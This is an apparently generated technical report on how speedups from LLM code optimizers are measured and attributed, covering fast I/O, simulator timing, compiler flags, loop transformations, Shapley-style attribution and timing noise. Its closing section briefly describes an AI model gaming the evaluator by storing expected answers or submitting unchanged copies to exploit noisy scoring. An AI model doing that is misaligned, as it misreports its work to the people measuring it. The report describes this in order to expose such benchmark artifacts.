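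Some competition problems have large inputs and need little computation. USACO Guide mentions one real test file of 10.3 MB, though the largest output file it knows of is only about 2.8 MB. But many beginners' problems have very small inputs. *ECO* (2025), a method that gives a model written advice on what slows a program down, includes an example program that reads a number k and a string and prints the first k characters. The advice is to replace cin and cout with getchar and printf. On a short string, this saves at most a few microseconds of reading. It may also shorten startup, since a program that uses cin must first set up the C++ streams.

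Fast I/O does not speed up a library function that receives its data in memory. A sorting routine called with an array, for example, parses no text and prints nothing, so faster I/O would not improve its result in a benchmark that times only the call.

Benchmark designers can also make these edits in advance. The SPEC CPU suite measures processors and memory, so differences in disks, file systems and networks would add noise to its results. *SPEC CPU* (2026) describes how its designers traced the system calls of candidate programs, replaced `endl` with `'\n'`, collected output in memory before writing it and merged repeated openings of the same file. An optimizer that starts from these programs cannot gain much by making the same changes, while the full gain is still available in competition programs written by beginners.

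### What a simulator charges for

Shypula and colleagues timed programs on a processor simulated in gem5, which has two modes. In full-system mode, gem5 boots a real Linux kernel and simulates the kernel's work along with the program's. In system-call emulation (SE) mode, gem5 does the kernel's job itself. According to *The gem5 Simulator* (2020), SE mode ignores the timing of system calls and device accesses, among other things.

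In SE mode, a system call therefore takes almost no simulated time. According to Babaie's training slides, *Running Things on gem5*, the call appears to the simulated program as a single instruction, while the real machine reads and writes any files. A competition program that prints thousands of lines with endl makes many system calls, so the usual defence of the mode doesn't cover it. That defence, given for example in *The Granularity Gap Problem* (2021), a study of computer memory, is that the omission hardly matters for programs that make little use of the operating system, because they make few system calls. According to a gem5art tutorial, full-system results are more realistic when interaction with the operating system is a significant part of the work.

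It is not clear which mode Shypula and colleagues used. They call gem5 a "full system simulator", but gem5's developers also use this as a general description. The processor configuration they cite, darchr's *gem5 skylake config*, includes scripts for both modes, and their code's documentation does not name one. They ran over 42.8 million simulations to label their dataset and cut off any program that took more than two minutes. This is weak evidence for SE mode, because booting Linux in a detailed simulation is slow, but gem5 can also start from a checkpoint saved after the boot.

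The mode matters because SE mode would count some I/O gains and miss others. In either mode, the simulator executes the program's own instructions, including cin's calls to the C library for each character and the work of parsing numbers, so it would measure the gain from an edit that reduces them. SE mode would leave out the time each flush spends in the kernel. If a program spent 1 microsecond per line of output on its own instructions and 4 microseconds in the kernel because of endl, SE mode would count only the 1 microsecond. In USACO Guide's test, each flush took roughly 4.6 microseconds.

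| Edit | Speedup on a real machine | Speedup in SE mode |
|---|---|---|
| Replace endl with `'\n'`, removing nearly all the kernel time | about 5× | about 1× |
| Parse numbers faster, halving the program's own time | 1.1× | 2× |

The two measurements would rank these two kinds of edit in opposite order. Replacing cin and cout with scanf and printf, the typical I/O edit in the PIE study, combines both kinds, so its simulated speedup could be too high or too low, depending on how often the original program flushed its output.

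If Shypula and colleagues did use SE mode, it also influenced what their models learned. They kept a pair of programs for training only if the later one ran more than 10% faster in gem5. A human edit that only removed flushes could have missed that threshold, while one that only sped up parsing could have passed more easily than it would have on a real computer.

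## Compiler flags, loop unrolling and memory layout

A programmer can also speed up a program by changing how the compiler translates it, or by rewriting its loops and data to better suit the processor. Optimizing compilers already make many of these changes. The survey *The New Compiler Stack* (2026) describes a model trained to make four such edits to C and C++ source code. Two of them are constant folding, which replaces 60 * 60 with 3600, for example, and dead-code elimination, which removes calculations whose results are never used. GCC and Clang do both at -O1.

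### Flags and pragmas

Without optimization, GCC copies a variable from memory into the processor each time the program uses it, and copies it back after each change. With optimization, it keeps frequently used variables in registers, the few storage places inside the processor. It also merges small functions into the code that calls them. This matters in C++ because even fetching an element of a vector (a resizable list) is a function call. These two changes explain much of the speed difference between unoptimized and optimized programs. Raising the optimization level from -O2 to -O3 usually adds much less.

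Programmers can also request an optimization level in the source code with a pragma, a line that gives the compiler instructions. The line `#pragma GCC optimize("O3")` applies -O3 to the functions below it, regardless of the command-line setting. Competition programmers use it because the contest site chooses the command line. Other pragmas apply to a single loop. `#pragma GCC unroll 4` requests unrolling. With `#pragma GCC ivdep`, the programmer asserts that the loop's iterations don't depend on one another, and the program may give wrong answers if they do. *HintPilot* (2026) uses a model to write compiler hints for individual parts of a program, whereas earlier work mostly chose flags for the whole program or tuned one phase of compilation.

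Pragmas can distort a benchmark even when the harness compiles both programs with the same command. Suppose the original takes 10 seconds without optimization and 4 seconds at -O3, and the rewrite contains the -O3 pragma and takes 3.2 seconds. If the harness compiles without optimization, it reports a speedup of 3.1×. Adding the same pragma to the original reduces the speedup to 1.25×. If any of the flags below applies only to the rewrite, the measured speedup likewise includes the flag's effect.

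By default, GCC and Clang usually produce PC programs that run on any 64-bit Intel or AMD processor, even one from the early 2000s. The flag `-march=native` lets the compiler use every instruction that the compiling machine supports. The main benefit is wider vector instructions, which can handle four or eight double-precision numbers at a time instead of the default two. No optimization level includes this flag, because the program could crash on a machine that lacks the newer instructions. A pragma in the source code, such as `#pragma GCC target("avx2")`, has a similar effect.

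Computers round floating-point results, so the order of additions matters. In double precision, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding when it is added to a much larger number. At `-O3`, compilers keep the programmer's order. The flag `-ffast-math` lets them reorder additions and replace division by multiplication with a rounded reciprocal. It also lets them assume that infinity and "not a number" values never occur, so a check for invalid results may stop working. GCC's `-Ofast` level combines this flag with `-O3`. A test that compares six digits of the output may pass even though later digits have changed.

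In profile-guided optimization, the programmer compiles a version of the program that counts how often each part runs, runs it on sample inputs, and compiles again using the counts. The compiler can then place the common path through the code contiguously, inline the functions called most often, and move rarely used code out of the way. With -O3 alone, the compiler has no record of the program running and has to estimate which branches are common. The gain depends on how well the sample inputs match real use. Profiling on a benchmark's own inputs makes the speedup look larger than users will see, but the program stays correct on other inputs, unlike programs that use some handwritten shortcuts for particular test data.

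### Loop unrolling and vector instructions

This loop adds up n floating-point numbers stored in the array a:

```
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    s += a[i];
```

Each pass performs one addition and three instructions of loop control: increase i, compare it with n, and jump back to the start. Loop unrolling copies the body several times so that the loop control runs less often. Unrolled by four, the loop becomes:

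```
for (i = 0; i + 3 < n; i += 4) {
    s += a[i];
    s += a[i+1];
    s += a[i+2];
    s += a[i+3];
}
for (; i < n; i++)
    s += a[i];
```

The second loop handles the numbers left over when n is not a multiple of four. For 1,024 numbers, unrolling reduces the instructions from 4,096 to 1,792, but the program may run no faster. Each addition needs the total from the one before, and a floating-point addition typically takes about four processor cycles, during which the processor can do the loop control.

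Keeping four separate totals removes the wait. The loop adds a[i] to s0, a[i+1] to s1 and so on, and the program adds the four totals together at the end. Four additions can then overlap. Vector instructions go further by adding four numbers to four totals at once. The table is for a processor that can start one addition, ordinary or vector, in each cycle and finish it four cycles later, with all the data already in the cache. It leaves out the final step of combining the totals.

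| Version | Addition instructions | Loop-control instructions | Cycles | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 1,024 | 3,072 | 4,096 | 1× |
| Unrolled by four, one total | 1,024 | 768 | 4,096 | 1× |
| Unrolled by four, four totals | 1,024 | 768 | 1,024 | 4× |
| Vectors of four, one vector total | 256 | 768 | 1,024 | 4× |
| Vectors of four, four vector totals | 256 | 192 | 256 | 16× |

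When a loop adds up integers, the order of the additions doesn't affect the result, and both GCC and Clang use vector instructions for it at -O3. Unrolling the loop by hand gains little and can make it harder for the compiler to recognize. With floating-point numbers, keeping several running totals changes the order of the additions, so neither compiler will do it at -O3 without -ffast-math. A model that writes four totals by hand can therefore produce code that runs much faster than the simple loop compiled at -O3, but the last digits of the answer may change, as they may with the flag.

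Unrolling can also change results more seriously. *SysLLMatic* (Peng, Gupte and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that gives a model performance measurements and a catalogue of 43 optimization patterns. One of its examples is a Java loop that repeatedly replaces each value in a grid with a weighted average of itself and its four neighbours. The original loop works from left to right, so each update uses the left neighbour's new value. The model's version handles two values per pass but calculates both before storing either, so the second uses its left neighbour's old value.

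This lets the two calculations overlap, which may explain part of the speedup. It also makes the two programs produce different values after the same number of sweeps, although both may eventually converge to the same solution. Peng and colleagues still count the program as correct, and report finding no discrepancies in this benchmark when they inspected the rewrites by hand.

Unrolling can also make a program slower, because the longer code takes up more of the processor's instruction cache. *Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) gives an example in which unrolling a loop by four produced a speedup of 0.88×, which is a slowdown. An edit that speeds up a program on one processor can slow it down on another.

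### Loop order and data layout

Processors fetch data from memory in blocks, usually of 64 bytes, enough for eight double-precision numbers. C and C++ store a table row by row. In a table with 4,096 columns, the next number in a row is 8 bytes away and the next number in a column is 32,768 bytes away. A loop that moves along the rows needs a new block for every eighth number, while one that moves down the columns needs a new block for every number. Moving along a row also lets one vector instruction load several neighbouring numbers. This is why changing the loop order in the matrix multiplication example gave a 6.5× speedup.

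At `-O3`, GCC tries to swap loops that are in a bad order, but only when it can determine that the swap is safe and estimates that it will help. It often can't determine this for complicated loops. *Do Large Language Models Understand Performance Optimization?* (Cui, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which Codee, an automatic code analysis tool, recommends a swap in a simple matrix multiplication compiled with `gcc -O3`. Codee analyzes code without running it, so its recommendation doesn't show that GCC had failed to make the swap.

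Replacing C++ vectors with fixed arrays is another common edit in competition programs. A vector allocates memory while the program runs and moves its contents to a larger block when it is full. With GCC's library, which doubles the size each time, adding a million numbers one by one causes 20 moves and copies about a million numbers. An array declared as `int a[1000000]` outside any function has all its space from the start. Reading an element takes about the same time from either one once an optimizing compiler has inlined the vector's access functions. The compiler generally can't remove the repeated copying, because the number of elements isn't known at compile time.

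Calling the vector's `reserve` function with the expected size also avoids the copying, and the vector can still grow if the estimate is too low. A fixed array fails on inputs beyond its size, which is a problem in most software other than competition programs with stated limits.

The difference is larger for tables. A vector of vectors stores each row in a separate block of memory, so reading an element may require looking up its row's address first, and the rows may be far apart. A two-dimensional array keeps all the rows together. Compilers don't normally convert a vector of vectors into a two-dimensional array at -O3.

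### Models compared with compilers

In *Performance-Aligned LLMs for Generating Fast Code* (2024), Nichols, Polasam and colleagues trained a 6.7-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 million competition programs with measured running times, plus 10,000 synthetic examples. They then asked it to speed up the 30 programs of PolyBench, a collection of small numerical programs for testing compilers. Their best version, trained by reinforcement learning, had an expected speedup above 1× from a single attempt on 26 of the 30. The largest expected speedup was 22.4×, on a program that performs three matrix multiplications. They attribute many of the gains to loop unrolling and cache-friendly data access.

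The compiler settings behind the 22.4× speedup on matrix multiplication are not stated, so it is unclear how much of it -O3 would have achieved. In the MIT matrix multiplication example, loop order and compiler optimization together gave 21×, so a 22.4× speedup doesn't require a better algorithm.

Merouani and colleagues used the same collection to test COMPILOT, a system in which the model chooses loop transformations from a list and never writes the program itself. The options include unrolling, swapping loops, dividing the work among processor cores, and tiling (working through the data in small blocks that fit in the cache). Tiramisu, a specialized compiler, checks that the chosen combination preserves the program's results, applies it and reports the running time. The model then tries again, up to 30 times in the main experiments. The researchers ran all 30 programs at five input sizes,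 mostly with Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The geometric mean speedup over the "original unoptimized code" was 2.66× for a single run and 3.54× for the best of five runs. The largest gains came from using many cores on a machine that can run 48 threads at once. One statistics program ran 339× faster on the largest input. Dividing work perfectly among 48 threads gives at most 48×, so the other changes, including tiling and unrolling, must have contributed at least another factor of 7. Several programs, such as Cholesky factorization, hardly improved because each step depends on earlier ones in complicated ways.

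Merouani and colleagues also compared COMPILOT with Pluto, an established tool that rearranges loops by mathematical rules without timing the result. The best of five COMPILOT runs produced code that was on average 2.94× faster than Pluto's, but this average depends heavily on input size.

| Input size | Speedup of COMPILOT (best of five) over Pluto |
|---|---|
| Smallest | 16.35× |
| Second smallest | 5.19× |
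| Second largest | 1.06× |
| Largest | 0.82× |

Pluto's rules suit large inputs, and its changes sometimes made programs slower on small ones. If a user kept the original program whenever Pluto slowed it down, COMPILOT's overall advantage would fall to 1.78×. Much of COMPILOT's advantage therefore comes from timing each attempt and discarding the bad ones, which a conventional tool could also do.

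When the researchers let the model rewrite the C code directly, the mean speedup was about 15% lower. Of the rewrites that ran faster and passed the first output check, 17.6% gave wrong answers on random inputs.

Peng and colleagues compared compiler settings alone with their model's rewrites. They tested 164 small C++ programs from the HumanEval benchmark, five numerical Java programs from SciMark2 and five large Java applications from DaCapo.

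| Benchmark | Compiler settings alone | SysLLMatic |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (C++) | 1.36× | 1.69× |
| SciMark2 (Java) | 0.89× | 1.55× |
| DaCapo (Java) | 1.03× | 1.54× |

For the C++ programs, "compiler settings" means `gcc -O3`. It gave a speedup, so the baseline must have used weaker settings, and part of SysLLMatic's 1.69× may come from optimizations that `-O3` makes automatically. All the programs compiled with `-O3` were correct, compared with 88% for SysLLMatic, and `-O3` made slightly more programs at least 10% faster (23.8% against 23.2%). Peng and colleagues also tried OpenTuner, which searches for good combinations of compiler flags, and it averaged 1.36×, the same as `-O3`.

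The algorithm-level category covers the edits to 98 of the 164 programs, but it includes using faster instructions (14 programs) and running work in parallel (28), which normally give constant-factor gains. In another 24 programs, the model reserved space for vectors in advance.

In the Java tests, the baseline was already optimized, because Java normally compiles the busiest parts of a program while it runs. The tests therefore compare two sets of settings. Most of the flags in the "compiler" version restate Java's usual defaults, but one limits the inlining of frequently called functions to those of at most 100 bytes, instead of the usual 325. This may partly explain why some programs slowed down.

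SysLLMatic's average speedup of 1.54× on the five large applications comes almost entirely from BioJava, a program that analyses biological sequences. The model made BioJava 3.62× faster by spreading the work over several threads, which more than doubled its processor time. The other four applications averaged only 1.02×. The compiler settings did better than SysLLMatic on three of the five applications, but slowed the other two, BioJava and GraphChi, by 20–40%.

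Peng and colleagues also applied the compiler settings to the applications the model had rewritten. The combination improved performance further in BioJava, PMD (a code checker) and ZXing (a barcode reader). In GraphChi, the model's edits didn't make up for the slowdown the settings had caused. Multiplying the two gains is therefore not a reliable way to predict the combined speedup.

A compiler may miss an optimization because it lacks a fact a programmer would know. Suppose a function adds the arrays `b` and `c` and stores the results in `a`. If `a` might overlap `b` in memory, storing one result could change a number the function needs later, so the compiler can't safely compute several results at once. For a loop this simple, the compiler can add a run-time check for overlap, but in more complicated code it may just compute the results one at a time. A person or a model can read the rest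 of the program, see that the arrays never overlap, and add C's `restrict` keyword to tell the compiler so.

Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Recover Semantic Optimization Opportunities That Compilers Miss?*, tested five models on 120 C and C++ programs with such missed opportunities. They wrote 100 for the test and based the other 20 on code from six scientific computing projects. The facts the compilers missed were of three kinds. Some were low-level, such as that two arrays never overlap. Others concerned the data as a whole, such as that a list is always sorted. For the third kind, the model had to recognize that a series of loops performs a familiar operation, such as computing running totals, that has a faster implementation. The second and third kinds can lead to algorithmic gains as well as constant-factor ones. For example, a sorted list can be searched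 much faster.

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) gives an example of the third kind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognized that an inner loop counted the 1s in a number's binary form and replaced it with a built-in operation of LLVM, the software Clang is built on. LLVM had not made this replacement itself, but it could then use vector instructions to process eight numbers in each pass. The paper describes the change as an asymptotic improvement, but by the definition used here it is a constant-factor gain because the numbers have only 32 bits.

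Jiang and colleagues compiled each original program in three ways: at -O3, with profile-guided optimization, and with link-time optimization, which lets the compiler optimize across files it would normally compile separately. They compared against the fastest of the three, which is a much stronger baseline than an unoptimized program.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a correct rewrite at least 1.05× as fast as this baseline in 83.3% of its attempts, compared with 63.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 41.7% for GPT-5.4 mini, and 5–6% for the two weakest models. The median speedup of GPT-5.6 Sol's correct rewrites was 2.10×. The gains were largest for low-level facts, where its median was 3.10×.

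Gains were much smaller on the programs based on real projects. The five models' median speedups for correct rewrites ranged from 1.95× to 7.29× on the purpose-built programs and from 1.04× to 1.29× on the real ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate fell from 86.6% to 67.0%. These figures come from favourable cases, because Jiang and colleagues included a program only if they already had a rewrite that beat the compiler by at least 5%. They ran everything on a single Apple computer with one version of Clang, and a different compiler or processor might miss different optimizations.

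## Dividing a speedup among the edits that caused it

When a rewritten program has both a new algorithm and faster I/O, there is no single figure for how much of the speedup came from the algorithm, because the effect of each edit depends on which other edits are already in place. In the PIE program that replaced two sorts with a running maximum and minimum, the model also replaced cin with scanf. The example below uses these two changes with invented timings.

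The original program takes 100 milliseconds: 60 for I/O, 30 for sorting and 10 for everything else. Fast I/O cuts the 60 to 12. Replacing the sorts with a single scan through the data cuts the 30 to 3.

| Version | I/O (ms) | Sort or scan (ms) | Rest (ms) | Total (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1× |
| Fast I/O only | 12 | 30 | 10 | 52 | 1.92× |
| Scan only | 60 | 3 | 10 | 73 | 1.37× |
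| Both edits | 12 | 3 | 10 | 25 | 4.0× |

Multiplying the two separate speedups gives 1.92 × 1.37 = 2.63, well below the combined speedup of 4.0. Successive speedups multiply, but each must be measured from the program the previous edit produced. If fast I/O comes first, the scan cuts the running time from 52 milliseconds to 25, a speedup of 2.08×, and 1.92 × 2.08 = 4.0. If the scan comes first, fast I/O cuts it from 73 milliseconds to 25, a speedup of 2.92×, and 1.37 × 2.92 = 4.0. Fast I/O therefore gives a speedup of 1.92× or 2.92×, and the scan 1.37× or 2.08×, depending on which edit comes first.

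### Amdahl's law

The rule behind these numbers is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If one part of a program takes a fraction p of the running time, and an edit makes that part s times faster, the speedup of the whole program is

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

I/O takes 60% of the original program's running time, so making it 5 times faster speeds up the program by 1/(0.4 + 0.12) = 1.92×. After the scan has shortened the running time to 73 milliseconds, I/O takes 82% of it, and the same edit gives 2.92×. Reducing I/O time to zero would give the largest speedup possible from any I/O edit, which is 2.5× on the original program and 5.6× after the scan.

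When edits affect separate parts of a program, as these do, each saves the same amount of time whichever is applied first. Fast I/O saves 48 milliseconds and the scan saves 27, so dividing the credit by time saved gives I/O 64% and the scan 36%.

When two edits speed up the same part of a program, the time one saves depends on whether the other has been made. In one of their experiments, Liu and colleagues ran the same code from GROMACS, a program that simulates the motion of molecules, with and without vector instructions, on one thread and on four. Vector instructions made it 2.4× faster on one thread and 2.1× faster on four, a fairly stable ratio, but they saved 62 seconds on one thread and only 16 on four.

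In the QiboTN rewrite described earlier, neither measure is stable. Liu and colleagues timed all eight combinations of three edits. The version with none of the edits took about 77 seconds. On their own, sending more circuits to the simulator saved 26 seconds and loading the libraries later saved 1 second, but together they saved 69 seconds.

Such interactions seem to be common. Liu and colleagues reviewed a sample of 480 runs by five agents and estimated that in 52% of them (plus or minus about 11 points) the speed or correctness of an optimization depended on a build setting, a runtime setting or which part of the code ran.

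### Removing one edit at a time

The simplest test is to undo one edit in the finished rewrite and time the result. In the 100-millisecond example, undoing fast I/O makes the rewrite 2.92× slower and undoing the scan makes it 2.08× slower. These figures show what a programmer would lose by dropping either edit, but they do not divide the speedup between the edits, because their product is 6.1 and the speedup is only 4.0.

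The excess can be much larger. In QiboTN, undoing the simulator edit slowed the program about 9.5×, and undoing the later loading slowed it about 6.4×. These slowdowns multiply to about 61×, but the two edits together sped up the program by less than 10×. Undoing either edit also removes the gain that needed both, so multiplying the slowdowns counts that gain twice.

The opposite error occurs when two edits do the same job. Suppose a loop runs 4× faster if the programmer either writes vector instructions by hand or lets the compiler use them, and doing both gives no further gain. Undoing either edit alone doesn't slow the loop, so each scores 1.0× on this test, even though the loop runs 4× faster than before.

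### Averaging over orders

*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) explains that, in financial forecasts, adding the changes one by one accounts for the whole difference in any order, but the share credited to each change depends on the order. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory to divide a group's earnings among its members, averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. These averages still add up to the whole difference.

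Speedups multiply, so the calculation uses their logarithms, which add. For the 100-millisecond program:

| Order | Fast I/O | Scan | Share to I/O | Share to scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I/O first | 1.92× | 2.08× | 47% | 53% |
| Scan first | 2.92× | 1.37× | 77% | 23% |
| Average of the logarithms | 2.37× | 1.69× | 62% | 38% |

The averaged speedups multiply to 4.0, as they should. Someone could truthfully report the first row to present the rewrite as mainly algorithmic, or the second to dismiss it.

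With k edits, let v(S) be the logarithm of the speedup when the program contains only the edits in the set S. The credit for edit i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other edits, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the edits in S come before i. With two edits, the formula gives the average of the two cases in the table. *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025) uses the two-factor version to split a change in a model's success rate into the part due to how often its programs compile and the part due to how often the compiled programs are correct.

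For Liu and colleagues' QiboTN timings, the method attributes about 59% of the speedup to the simulator edit and about 41% to the later loading. The third edit, which reused a result calculated earlier, gets no share because the test circuits never reached that code. Dividing the seconds saved instead of the logarithms gives 68% and 32%.

These percentages depend on conventions. The method splits the joint gain from two edits equally to avoid favouring either, but no measurement supports that split. The result also depends on what counts as one edit. If the I/O edit in the example were counted as two, one that cut reading from 40 milliseconds to 8 and one that cut printing from 20 to 4, the scan's share of the same speedup would fall from 38% to 36%.

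The method also requires timing many versions of the program, 8 for three edits and 1,024 for ten, unless the tester settles for a random sample of orders. Some versions may not compile or may give wrong answers, because one edit may rely on variables that another introduced.

### The same edits on larger inputs

The division of the speedup changes with input size. Suppose the 100-millisecond program goes from reading 100,000 pairs of numbers to reading a million. I/O and the scan take ten times as long, sorting takes twelve times as long because it grows as n log n, and the remaining 10 milliseconds stay fixed. The scan's share rises only from 38% to 43%.

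Another program has the same timings of 60, 30 and 10 milliseconds. A quadratic method takes the 30 milliseconds, and the rewrite replaces it with a linear method that takes 3. The last two columns show the linear method's share of the credit, first by averaged logarithms and then by time saved.

| Program | Input | Speedup from both edits | Fast I/O alone | New method alone | Share, logarithms | Share, time saved |
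|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort replaced by scan | Original size | 4.0× | 1.92× | 1.37× | 38% | 36% |
| Sort replaced by scan | 10 times larger | 6.1× | 1.98× | 1.52× | 43% | 41% |
| Quadratic replaced by linear | Original size | 4.0× | 1.92× | 1.37× | 38% | 36% |
| Quadratic replaced by linear | 10 times larger | 23× | 1.15× | 5.6× | 75% | 86% |
| Quadratic replaced by linear | 100 times larger | 203× | 1.02× | 48× | 86% | 98% |
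| Quadratic replaced by linear | 1,000 times larger | 2,003× | 1.00× | 477× | 91% | 99.8% |

As the input grows, the linear method's share of the speedup approaches 100% by either measure, but more slowly when calculated with logarithms. On the largest input, fast I/O does not speed up the original program. But once the linear method is in place, I/O takes up nearly all the remaining time, so the same edit makes the program 4.2× faster. Averaging over the two orders of applying the edits still gives I/O credit for that gain.

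A statement such as "62% of the speedup came from I/O" should include the input size. A scaling test shows whether that share is likely to hold on other inputs.

### Giving the baseline the same treatment

The most useful approach is often to improve the baseline instead of dividing the speedup. The tester applies the easy, well-known edits to the original program too, then compares it with the rewrite. In the 100-millisecond example, the original with fast I/O takes 52 milliseconds and the rewrite takes 25, so the new method gives a 2.08× speedup. This is the right figure for a claim that a model found a better method, because any programmer could have added the fast I/O.

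The PIE study compiles both the original and the edited program at -O3, so its reported speedups don't come from different compiler flags. They can still include gains from faster I/O, such as replacing cin in the original program.

Liu and colleagues built an equal-treatment baseline for build and runtime settings by fixing a recipe before any test that left the source code unchanged. The recipe used the highest standard optimization level with all the processor's instructions, then each application's own option for vector instructions, and then one thread or process per available core. It excluded -ffast-math and similar flags.

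| Task | Speedup from settings alone | Speedup by GPT-6 Astra in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| GROMACS | 2.23× | 2.18× to 2.21× |
| A solver for a large system of equations | 0.995× | 28.9× to 36.7× |
| QiboTN | 1.009× | 7.9× to 11.5× |
| Text generation with a language model | 0.990× | 11.1× to 11.9× |

The agent appeared to double the speed of GROMACS, but that gain disappears against the improved baseline. GROMACS was the only one of the 32 tasks on which settings alone gave more than a 1.25× speedup, and using the improved baseline lowered the agents' average scores by just 0.5 to 2.4 points. In this benchmark, settings account for little of what the agents achieved, partly because some of the original programs already had good settings.

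The baseline and the rewrite cannot always be treated equally. On eight tasks, the first step of the recipe changed the numerical output enough to fail the comparison with the original, so the baseline had to keep its old settings. Someone also has to decide which edits are simple enough to include in the baseline. Few people would object to fast I/O and compiler flags, but reserving space for a vector or reordering a loop is less clear, and each addition to the baseline lowers the rewrite's speedup.

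### ACCLAIM

*Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (April 2026) gives an unusually detailed account of where the speedup from its system, ACCLAIM, came from. ACCLAIM lets a model edit a C program's source code, the compiler's intermediate code (the form between source and machine instructions) and the assembly code. Another model decides which of these to work on next. The paper measures speedup against clang at -O3 on a sample of 100 competition programs.

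| Stage | Speedup credited within ACCLAIM | Speedup from an agent limited to that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 1.222× | 1.18× |
| Intermediate code | 1.012× | 1.04× |
| Assembly code | 1.010× | 1.03× |
| All three | 1.248× | |

The credited speedups multiply to the total, apart from rounding, and on a log scale source-code edits get 90% of the credit. But the speedups were measured only in the orders the guiding model happened to choose. Edits to intermediate code gave a 1.04× speedup when an agent could make no other kind of edit, but were credited with 1.012× in the full system. The paper warns that the contributions are not independent or cleanly separable, partly because an edit at one stage can enable or prevent an edit at another. The guiding model also used more than half of its 804 calls on source code, so the shares partly reflect how it divided its calls. They do not separate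 algorithmic from constant-factor gains, because a source-code edit can produce either.

The paper looks more closely at one program, which calculates how many days a player needs to reach a target score in a game. The model replaced a multiplication by 7 with a shift and a subtraction (8x − x), which raised the speedup from 1.06× to 1.16×. LLVM can make this replacement too, but its cost model led it to keep the multiplication. The edit made the program 1.09× faster than it was just before, which is 61% of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale.

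Averaging over the possible orders of the edits would need one more timing, of the original program with only the multiplication changed, and the paper does not report it. If the earlier edits had affected other parts of the program, changing the multiplication alone would have saved the same amount of time, and its averaged share would be 59%. With speedups this small, the order hardly matters. The multiplication change is also clearly a constant-factor gain.

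The paper does not divide its largest speedup, 1,384×, among the edits that caused it. The program finds a path through a grid with blocked squares, and the speedup is an average over ten grids from 5 × 5 to 1,000 × 1,000. The paper highlights one edit, which requests memory for the whole grid at once instead of row by row, and mentions that simplifying the search also helped.

The highlighted edit is unlikely to be the main cause of the 1,384× speedup. By Amdahl's law, it could have produced that speedup alone only if the memory requests had taken at least 99.93% of the original running time. A grid with 1,000 rows needs only about a thousand requests, which normally take well under a millisecond in total, while reading its million squares takes far longer. Nearly all of the gain probably came from the changes to the search, but a scaling test would be needed to tell whether those changes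 were algorithmic.

That program's 1,384× speedup also accounts for about a third of the logarithm of the 1.248× geometric mean across the 100 programs. Without it, the mean would be about 1.16×. The agent that edited only source code had a higher median speedup than ACCLAIM (1.12× against 1.10×), so the evidence that working at three stages beats working at one depends heavily on this one program.

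The bit-counting function described earlier, which covers every number from 1 to k, shows that one edit can depend completely on another. The compiler could use vector instructions, which gave a further 4× according to the paper, only after the model's edit. Removing one edit at a time would credit the full 4× to both the model and the compiler, while averaging over orders would credit half to each.

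In a separate attempt on the source code, the model replaced the whole calculation with a loop over the binary digits of k, which takes about 20 passes when k is a million. The built-in operation and the vector instructions then save no time, because the loop they speed up no longer exists.

### Counting edits and weighing them

Many studies sort a model's edits into types and count them, as Shypula and colleagues did for PIE. These counts show how often a model makes each type of edit but are a poor measure of how much of the speedup it caused. Suppose a model makes ten programs faster, nine of them by 1.1× through fast I/O and one by 50× through a better algorithm. Fast I/O accounts for 90% of the edits, but only 18% of the sum of the log speedups and less than 2% of the gain in the arithmetic mean.

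Liu and colleagues counted the kinds of edits agents made and roughly estimated how much time each kind saved. Of 476 runs, 225 changed the computation itself, for example by reusing earlier results, and 132 added parallel or vector code. Among runs by the same model on the same task, those that changed the computation saved 8.0 percentage points more of the original running time than those that didn't, and those that added parallel or vector code saved 8.9 points more.

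For changes to compiler and build settings, the difference was −0.7 points (95% interval −6.4 to 6.4), so the data are consistent with a moderate effect in either direction. These comparisons are only a rough way to weigh edits, because the runs may differ in more than one edit. For example, a run with parallel code may also contain other edits that a run without it lacks, and the measured difference includes their effects.

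## Speedups that exist only in the benchmark

Dividing a speedup among edits makes sense only if the speedup is real. A benchmark artifact is a measured speedup that disappears when the inputs, the machine or the timing procedure change. Timing errors can produce one even when the program hasn't changed. Test inputs that are too small may fail to reveal that an edit removed necessary work. A model can also fit its edit to the evaluator, for example by storing the expected answers.

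### Timing noise

Shypula and colleagues measured timing error by using Hyperfine, a precise benchmarking tool, to time 500 pairs in which the "slow" and "fast" programs were identical. Every speedup should have been 1×, but the mean was 1.12×, with a standard deviation of 0.36, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. The running times recorded in CodeNet, the collection of competition programs behind their dataset, also differed by a factor of 2.44 for two submissions of identical code to the same problem.

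Random timing errors don't cancel out when researchers average ratios. Suppose other activity on the machine makes each run of a program equally likely to take 10 or 20 milliseconds. When the program is compared with itself, the ratio is 1 half the time, 2 a quarter of the time and 0.5 a quarter of the time. The arithmetic mean is 1.125, because a false doubling adds 1 to the ratio and a false halving subtracts only 0.5. The scoring conventions described at the start of the report add to the error.

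| Scoring of an unchanged program | Mean "speedup" | Share "at least 10% faster" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ratio, one attempt | 1.125× | 25% |
| Slower results counted as 1.0, one attempt | 1.25× | 25% |
| Slower results counted as 1.0, best of eight attempts | about 1.5× | about 50% |

A model that returned eight unchanged copies of every program would therefore score about 1.5× on this machine. The usual remedy is to time each program repeatedly. If the harness kept the fastest of ten runs, it would almost always record 10 milliseconds for the original and each copy. Shypula and colleagues avoided the problem by using the gem5 simulator instead.

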